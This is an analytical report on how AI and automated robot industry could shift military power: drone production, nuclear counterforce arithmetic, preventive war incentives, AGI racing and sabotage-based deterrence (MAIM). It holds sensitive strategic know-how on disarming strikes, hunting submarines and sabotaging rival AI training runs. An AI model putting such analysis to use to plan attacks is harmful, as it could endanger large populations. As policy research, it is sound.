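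Culture can keep bad systems in use as well as block good ones. The Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft.

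American programmes to buy drones in large numbers have had mixed results:

- **Replicator**, launched in 2023, aimed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades at about $100,000 each.
- **Drone Dominance** offers more than $1 billion in contracts. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.
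- **SkyFoundry**, an Army partnership with industry, aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years, but is too new to judge.
- **LUCAS** went from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year, through a company that may have as few as fifteen employees.

The U.S. Army expected to make at least 10,000 small drones a month in the United States from 2026, according to *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025). Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones in 2026. At that rate, Ukraine would produce the Army's monthly target in about twelve hours.

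Training is another limit. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and its soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. The US Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Even with more autonomous drones, crews would have to learn when to trust the software. In 2024 an American warship captain facing attacks by Yemen's Houthis delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

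Steckler expects a total war with a major power to lower most of these barriers, since politicians would approve money quickly and officers would have strong reasons to try new weapons. Shortages of parts and the work of integrating new systems would remain, and by then it might be too late to fix them. Ukraine's F-16s took a long time to become useful even though the country was fighting for survival. The United States agreed to their transfer in May 2023, the first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them well.

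All this evidence comes from armed forces run by people. An army of robots under AI command could receive new tactics as a software update, without hundreds of thousands of officers having to change their habits. But a government would have to trust such an army before building it, and the present barriers would slow the decision to build.

### Distance and a long war in the Pacific

Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem argue that China and its partners have pulled far ahead in defence industry, which could give China an advantage in a long war. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), which introduces their book of the same name, says the United States would need its allies' factories as well as its own, and would have to fit new technology to its existing ships and aircraft.

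Geography would add to China's advantage in a war over Taiwan. The island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point, so China could launch many cheap, short-range drones from its own territory. Guam, the nearest American territory with major bases, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, more than three times the range of LUCAS, so the United States would have to launch its cheap drones from ships, aircraft or allied territory. Drones from a factory in California would also spend weeks at sea, and China could sink some of the ships carrying them.

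Ferguson proposes drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. These would shorten the journey to the battlefield, but China could attack them more easily than factories in the United States. Drones stored on Taiwan before the war would already be in place, and they would be well suited to defence because an invasion fleet would have to cross open water within their range. American production might therefore contribute most by stocking Taiwan before a war. China's larger industry would matter more if the fighting lasted long enough to use up those stocks.

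### Could a small country outfight a large one?

Binder's claim that a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a populous one without it is most plausible for weapons that need few people. Suppose one country has 5 million people and another has 200 million, and each puts 2 percent of them into its drone forces. The small country has 100,000 people in its force and the large one has 4 million. If every drone in action needs six people, the small country can use about 17,000 drones at once and the large one about 667,000. To match the larger force, each person in the smaller one would have to support nearly seven drones, which automated factories alone would not make possible.

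Ferguson argues that AI strongly favours major powers over small ones, because they can afford more factories and data centres. This is persuasive when both sides automate, but Binder's claim is about a large country that has not automated. Wartime Britain partly supports Binder. It had fewer people than Japan but a more developed economy, and it made about 50 percent more combat aircraft than Japan from 1942 to 1944. But Britain also relied on imports and American aid, which a small country might not have.

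A small country would find it harder to recover from attacks. Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 as Germany occupied land where more than 60 million people had lived, but the Soviet Union kept fighting with what remained. A country of 5 million people might have all its power stations and chip factories within range of its neighbour's cheapest drones. The small country would need to destroy most of those drones early or defend its few important sites extremely well.

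Holding territory would be harder than defeating an army. When Japan attacked China in 1937, it had less than a third of China's population and a smaller economy, yet it occupied large areas. But China was too big to conquer completely, and the occupied part was too poor and rebellious to exploit systematically. Robots might reduce the number of soldiers an occupation needs, but they would have to police cities and tell fighters from civilians, which is much harder than destroying tanks.

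## Whether a larger robot force could overcome nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, argues that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, and he expects the same to hold against an enemy with swarms of AI-enabled drones. North Korea's economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally.

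A country with second-strike capability, meaning it can still hit back after a nuclear attack, is too dangerous to invade. A country usually has to defeat the enemy's army before it can do unlimited damage to the enemy's cities with conventional weapons. Nuclear missiles remove that requirement, so even a country that is losing badly on the battlefield can destroy its enemy's cities.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar point about Russia to 80,000 Hours.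 The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Moscow cares about most.

No nuclear power has ever conquered another, but that record covers only nine countries and about eighty years, and none of those countries had the kind of industrial lead considered here. If AI let a country disarm its rival, military strength, rather than willingness to risk nuclear war, would again decide conflicts between them.

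### What a disarming strike requires

A counterforce attack is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. States protect those weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for example), hiding them, and keeping many of them in different places. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

To disarm a major nuclear power, the leader in an AI race would have to destroy nearly all of that country's nuclear forces almost at once. It would also have to prevent the enemy from launching its weapons on detecting the attack, and intercept any surviving weapons that were launched. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that these tasks have always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

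Long-range attack drones would be of little use for the strike itself. At 180 kilometres an hour, a propeller drone takes more than four hours to fly 800 kilometres, while a missile can fly between the United States and Russia in about 30 minutes. A rival that saw a million drones coming would have hours to decide whether to launch its nuclear missiles. Drones already close to their targets would be more dangerous. Ukraine smuggled the drones for Operation Spiderweb deep into Russia before launching them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists small AI-steered drones among the threats to nuclear deterrence. IAPS considers whether miniature drones could block missile launch mechanisms with small explosions, but expects that dozens of warheads might still survive.

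### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos are easy to find and, though still hard to destroy, much easier to destroy than they used to be. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that improved accuracy and sensors are making nuclear arsenals vulnerable. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 percent chance today.

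If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, two modern warheads have a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo. In 1985, the same chance would have required 49 warheads. An attack on 200 silos now needs 400 warheads and leaves two silos intact on average, provided the enemy has not already launched. Better accuracy has increased the ability to destroy silos far more than greater production could. It might also make an attack more tempting, because accurate warheads can be less powerful. Pimpale estimates that a precise attack with very low-yield weapons could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

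Truck-mounted missile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after a satellite last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. If satellites passed over every minute, the area would shrink to about three square kilometres. Large numbers of cheap radar satellites could therefore make launchers much easier to find, because cutting the gap between sightings to a tenth cuts the search area to a hundredth. However, a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, and launchers keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight.

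### Submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The attacker would have to find every one, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

An automated industry could try to fill the sea with sensors to find submarines. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine ten kilometres away, watching the oceans would take more than a million drones. With a range of five kilometres, it would take more than four million. The industry might be able to build that many after several doublings of output. Interpreting the data would also be difficult, because a million drones that each gave one false alarm a month would produce over 30,000 a day.

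A cheaper method is to wait near the enemy's ports and follow each submarine as it leaves. During parts of the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But Winter-Levy says that even then the United States could not have carried out a complete disarming strike. Russia and China now keep their submarines closer to home, where their own sensors and drones can protect them.

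Satellites might help too. Pimpale suggests using radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down. The radar works only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather, so underwater drones would still have to do the continuous tracking.

Experts disagree about how vulnerable submarines already are. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, includes the objection that the two gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. This forecast would be less reassuring if AI made it possible to do 20 years of research in two.

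### Command systems

The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate, but more factories would help least with this. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

Hacking is the most plausible way to disrupt a nuclear launch system. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over such a system, but thinks it could confuse or delay the operators. An hour's delay might be enough if the attacker's missiles were already in the air. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and discovery could start the war. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less strategically than expected,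 though AI may change some of the reasons for this.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

### Missile defence and its price

Mass production would matter most for missile defence. A defence against a large attack has to track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

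Pimpale argues that AI could make it cheaper to intercept a missile than to build one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

In that example, the interceptor's price has to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult without robots. Research and office costs make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so eliminating them would make rockets two or three times cheaper. Some bought-in components would also get cheaper, because much of their price is research and testing, but most of the remaining savings would have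 to come from automated factories. A lead in AI alone would therefore be much less dangerous to a nuclear rival than a lead in both AI and industry.

The rival could also make its missiles harder to intercept at low cost, by adding decoys or using missiles that change course. Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate government could try to smuggle bombs into enemy cities.

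### How many warheads would get through

China has about 600 warheads. Suppose an attack destroyed 99 percent of them, and the attacker's defences had a 90 percent chance of intercepting each of the six that remained. The chance of intercepting all six would be 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, leaving a 47 percent chance that at least one got through.

| Warheads before the attack | Share destroyed | Warheads left | Chance at least one arrives (90% interception) | Chance at least one arrives (99% interception) |
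|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 600 | 90% | 60 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 15 | 79% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 75 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

The results depend heavily on interception, and a leader with very cheap interceptors could fire several at each warhead. If it fired three at each of the six warheads, and each interceptor had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that any warhead arrived would fall to 0.6 percent. But interceptors of the same design do not fail independently, because a decoy that fools the first one will probably fool the next two.

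Correlated failures make retaliation less likely but worse when it happens. Suppose the interceptors have a 90 percent chance of all working and a 10 percent chance of all failing. The chance that at least one of the six warheads arrives is then 10 percent, compared with 47 percent if failures were independent, but all six arrive when the defence fails. Failures in the strike can also be correlated. Suppose 100 of the 600 warheads are on one submarine, and the attacker destroys everything else but has a 6 percent chance of missing the submarine. The attack still destroys 99 percent of the warheads on average. Usually there is no retaliation, but about one time in seventeen the defence faces 100 warheads and lets through about ten.

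The attacker also would not know its true chances. Fearon points out that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose planners expect to destroy 99 percent of the warheads, but there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys have fooled them and the real figure is 80 percent. At 80 percent, 120 warheads would survive and 12 would get through. Including this possibility raises the average number arriving from 0.6 to 1.7.

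### How much damage would a leader accept?

Most academics who study deterrence think that a strike that leaves even a tenth of the enemy's warheads intact is pointless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. The American government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so preparing to limit the damage is worthwhile. Winter-Levy describes the disagreement as political rather than technical.

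The deterrence chapter in NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. That seems right for a leader deciding whether to start a war in peacetime. It is less convincing for a leader who expects a nuclear attack within the hour and thinks striking first would save most of the country. Under the definition of a decisive military advantage, a 47 percent chance of losing a city would be too great a risk for almost any peacetime goal, but whether a 1 percent chance is too great would depend on the leader.

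### Can hiders keep up with finders?

Lieber and Press expect the side searching for nuclear weapons to keep gaining on the side hiding them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to help the hiding side too. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an article in War on the Rocks, proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception automatically and feed an enemy's expensive sensors data that neither people nor software can interpret.

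Geist also co-wrote the 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, which develops the idea. According to ScienceBlog, such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move forces while no satellite was overhead, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army already teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI.

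The RAND report also argues that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Geist has argued elsewhere that finding all of an enemy's nuclear forces may therefore be impossible even for a superintelligence. NP-hardness alone does not justify that conclusion, because real cases are often easier than the worst ones. Delivery companies, for example, face NP-hard problems every day and find good enough routes. But a disarming strike needs an almost perfect answer, and the side hiding its forces can deliberately make the problem hard. The stronger part of the argument is that a computer cannot analyse information its sensors never collected.

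Industry could partly make up for bad information. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 convincing decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart could attack all 1,000, if it had enough accurate missiles and could track every vehicle. The outcome would then depend on whether adding a decoy costs the defender less than adding a missile costs the attacker. Decoys have the advantage today, because a truck with a fake missile on it is much cheaper than a real missile, but an attacker with an economy 16 times the size of its rival's might be able to afford enough missiles anyway.

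### Whether the defender would have time

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI probably won't end mutual assured destruction. Their conclusion depends on the threatened country adapting at least as fast as the leading country improves. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic because nuclear forces take so long to change. The United States, for example, began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031.

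Many countermeasures take much less time than building a submarine. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys or disperse its launchers within weeks or months, without advanced AI. It could also move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarines could not follow. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China.

An industrial build-up would also give more warning than a software breakthrough. Rivals would notice a million underwater drones or tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and Binder estimates that the factories for them would take years to build. But Winter-Levy says other countries might not know if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing satellite images it already had. The greatest danger to a defender would come from a country that already had many accurate missiles and secretly got better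 at finding targets.

Fearon disagrees most with Lieber and Press about weak nuclear powers. He uses North Korea to show how much security a small arsenal provides. Lieber and Press think the strongest countries can keep their forces safe, but that countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so. By the arithmetic above, small arsenals are clearly easier to destroy. A lead large enough to disarm North Korea might be far too small to disarm Russia.

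### How the weaker side could respond

A country that feared for its arsenal could build more warheads. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Armageddon on Autopilot* that China is heading for about 1,500 by 2035. To leave only six of those, an attacker would have to destroy 99.6 percent, compared with 99 percent of an arsenal of 600. Putting the new warheads on additional trucks and submarines would also give the attacker more targets, while putting ten on each missile instead of one would not. But an industrial leader might be able to add interceptors faster than its rival could add launchers.

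Dispersing the weapons makes them harder to destroy but also harder to control. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Crews that use their radios less are harder to find, but may miss an order to stop. If a government lets junior officers launch once its leaders have died, more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Fearon mentions hiding bombs on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the enemy's country. These bombs are meant to prevent war, but the discovery of one in a foreign city could cause it.

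Launch on warning means firing as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. It makes the attacker's accuracy almost irrelevant, because the silos would already be empty. It also leaves only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. If the policy carried a 1 percent annual chance of accidental launch, the chance over 20 years would be about 18 percent. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could arrive in about ten minutes, which would leave even less time to decide and tempt governments to automate the decision.

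Automation could also make nuclear threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the original of the article cited above, describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. A weaker country could see automation as a cheap way to deter a robot army it could not match. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, but Russia was not part of that agreement.

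AI could make some of these responses safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. Better decoys and better protection against hacking are much less risky than launch on warning.

### Gains too small for a nuclear response

A leader might not need to disarm its rival if it could win in small steps. Nuclear weapons have often failed to deter limited attacks. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia, Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. None of these led to a nuclear response, but none of the attackers was close to conquering its enemy. The cases show that a country can attack a nuclear power without provoking nuclear retaliation, but not how far a much stronger country could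 go.

Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cares about it. A country with a huge drone force could take a disputed island, then blockade a port, then stop its rival's aircraft from flying near the coast. Each step would look too small to justify risking nuclear war. IAPS uses the term "salami-slicing" for similar small steps in AI development, where there is also no obvious line that a rival could threaten to defend. Using robots could make the line harder to draw, because destroying machines does not anger the public as much as killing soldiers.

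Even small steps carry some risk of a nuclear response, and the risk adds up. If each of ten steps had a 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance over all ten would be about 40 percent. The later steps would probably be more dangerous, since the rival would have less left to lose. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), also by Lieber and Press, argues that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts think. A government that is losing a war may see a limited nuclear strike as its best chance of stopping the enemy, and the faster a robot army was winning, the more tempted the government would be.

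The leader could also wear down a rival's nuclear forces during a conventional war. Ukraine has already damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* states that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, and warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking such targets. Suppose a country with six missile submarines lost one a month to underwater drones that were also hunting its other submarines. Treating the first loss as the start of a disarming attack would risk nuclear war over one vessel, but by the fifth loss the country would have lost most of its second-strike capability.

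## The incentive to attack before a rival pulls ahead

If automated industry could lead to a decisive military advantage, a country about to fall behind would have a strong reason to launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later and is made without an imminent threat. It would have reason to attack while its rival's drone factories were still under construction and its own forces were still a match for its rival's. If it waited until it was already losing its missile submarines to underwater drones, it would be deciding very late.

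### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while its odds are better.

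Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as control of a sea, that is worth 1 in every period. Each state values a benefit one period later at 0.9 of its value today, so holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The winner of a war would get the prize for good, but each side would lose 0.1 to the damage in every period from then on. One state is in decline, and its chance of winning would be 0.5 in a war today but only 0.1 from the next period onwards.

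For the declining state, fighting now is worth:

10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4

The rising state could offer the entire prize today to avoid a war. In later periods, however, it would win nine wars out of ten. A war would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period to it, so it would insist on at least 0.8 and leave its rival no more than 0.2. The declining state's best peaceful outcome is therefore:

1 + (0.9 + 0.81 + …) × 0.2 = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

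No offer can prevent the war, even though both states would do better by sharing the prize equally forever, which would be worth 5 to each. The rising state would agree to that today, but it would have no reason to keep the agreement in the next period.

The result depends on how certain, fast and large the shift in power is, and on what a war would cost.

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Best peaceful outcome | Could an offer prevent war? |
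|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.8 | No |
| The shift has only a 50% chance of happening | 4 | 4.6 | Yes |
| The shift takes four periods, in equal steps | 4 | 4.8 | Yes |
| The declining state's chance falls to 0.3, not 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 | Yes |
| War costs each side 0.2 a period | 3 | 3.7 | Yes |

With the other numbers unchanged, war is unavoidable only if the shift is more than 67 percent likely. If the shift were certain, it would still lead to war if it took two periods, but not if it took three. The last row suggests why nuclear retaliation is such a strong reason to expect peace, since it would do far more damage than 0.2 a period.

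The example assumes that both governments know the odds and that a war settles the dispute permanently. The effect of an air strike on factories is much less lasting, because the owner can rebuild them.

### Factories give a rival warning, and time to strike

Satellites can photograph a robot factory under construction, and spies can count the machine tools it orders. The build-up would also take years, even in Binder's model. A rival could therefore be fairly certain of an industrial shift in power long before it was complete, whereas a software advance could happen quickly and be hard to confirm.

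In the example, an offer could prevent war in either of those cases. The most dangerous shift would be both fast and certain. This might happen if a country had already built thousands of factories and robots and then suddenly got much better AI to run them.

Slow growth also gives the rival more time to attack, but an attack becomes less useful each year. Suppose the leader has 100 robot factories and doubles the number every year, while its rival has enough missiles to destroy 100. An attack now would destroy them all. An attack in a year would destroy half of 200 and set the leader back a year. An attack in two years would destroy a quarter of 400 and set the leader back only five months. Unless its missile force grew as fast as the leader's industry, the rival would have to strike early, when the evidence about the factories' purpose was weakest.

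The rival could also use the time to build its own robot factories, protect its nuclear weapons or negotiate. These choices are less risky than an attack, and a country that expected to catch up would have little reason to start a war.

Iran has already attacked AI infrastructure, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. This shows that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether a government would start a war to destroy them.

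### Preventing a monopoly or protecting one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, they consider four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
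- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands once it is stronger.

The disputed prize example includes versions of the first three. The fourth matters because a government that expects a stronger neighbour to leave it alone loses little by waiting. Britain, for instance, does not fear an American invasion, even though the American economy is far larger.

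Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging country would have more hope of catching up. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

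A country that already had AGI would have reasons to attack, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. It could attack with better weapons, and would know from experience how valuable its monopoly was. Attacking could also increase its industrial lead. By the head-start formula, if output doubles every year, a strike on the rival's first few robot factories that delayed it by a year could double the leader's eventual advantage.

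The country that is behind may also have reasons not to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. This strategy would make sense given China's much larger manufacturing base, as long as Chinese leaders believed they could copy American advances quickly.

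Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. In RAND exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive American response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

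Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages in war are smaller than people expect, because armies adapt to one another and decisive victories over great powers are hard to achieve by any means. If policymakers agreed, they would have less reason to race or to keep their progress secret. Mueller similarly advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that the American government would struggle to do this, because companies seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate.

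### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing also make it dangerous. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival should see the project as a threat to its survival. The rival might risk a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, since it would only need to do enough damage to erase the leader's advantage.

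They see three situations in which a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence was, but advocates of racing assume they would. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might believe they could win, but that requires a close race, which the United States could lose.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months might be enough for one country to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. It is weaker against people who want a lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons, because a gradual advantage would rarely justify a war. The attacker in Katzke and Futerman's argument also has to believe the war would stay limited. If Chinese leaders thought bombing American data centres would probably lead to a nuclear exchange, they might accept the risk of American superintelligence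 instead.

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take the less optimistic view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

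In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between normal development and a faster approach that neglects safety, and exactly one reaches AGI first. If the gain from being first is larger than the perceived risks, both are likely to choose the faster approach. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still choose it, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a similar analysis to dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

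Governments have less reason to hold back on robot factories than on superintelligence. The factories would make houses and trains as well as drones, so a country that limited them would give up a lot even if its rival did the same. Governments could slow AI research because they all fear losing control of AI, but still build factories as fast as possible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly interfere with the training of its AI models or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. In a TIME article,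 *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that this standoff will become the norm as governments recognise the possibility.

The proposal assumes an enormous first-mover advantage, because no sensible government would risk a war to prevent a small one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objections, as Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, are practical. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Neither could be sure how close the other was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

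Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear weapons is backwards. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, while deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Each would watch the other closely for signs of a breakthrough, and a false alarm could start a war.

Experts disagree about how much a rival could observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. IAPS expects American cybersecurity to be too weak to stop China from following technical progress in American projects. But it adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If so, China might observe the progress leading to a breakthrough without recognising its importance.

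An industrial build-up would be easier to observe than an AI training run, but choosing when to attack it would be harder. Nobody can say whether it would take 50 robot factories or 500 to make a country dangerous, and all of them would have civilian uses. Doing lasting damage to factories would also take more open force than spoiling a training run. A cyberattack might stop a factory for days or weeks, but destroying its machines would probably require missiles or drones.

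Threatening to respond in kind might not deter such an attack. Mueller and his colleagues point out that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a more advanced one. The same would be true of robot factories. The leading country would have to threaten something worse, but its rival would be less likely to believe that threat if the sabotage were small or deniable.

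### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They think racing is dangerous because governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to work whether or not that expectation is correct. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

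Mazarr proposes a similar alternative to MAIM, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make their infrastructure and societies more resilient. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one country control. If one side suddenly pulled far ahead instead, its earlier promises would be hard to believe.

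In the example of the disputed prize, protecting the leader's industry deters an attack by making it less likely to succeed. If the declining state's present chance of winning were 0.35 instead of 0.5, fighting now would be worth 2.5, and the state would accept the peaceful outcome, worth 2.8. But it would still lose most of the prize later. Protection can therefore prevent a war without making the weaker side any safer in the long run, so the second half of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, countering a rival's new weapons, is just as important for the country that is behind.

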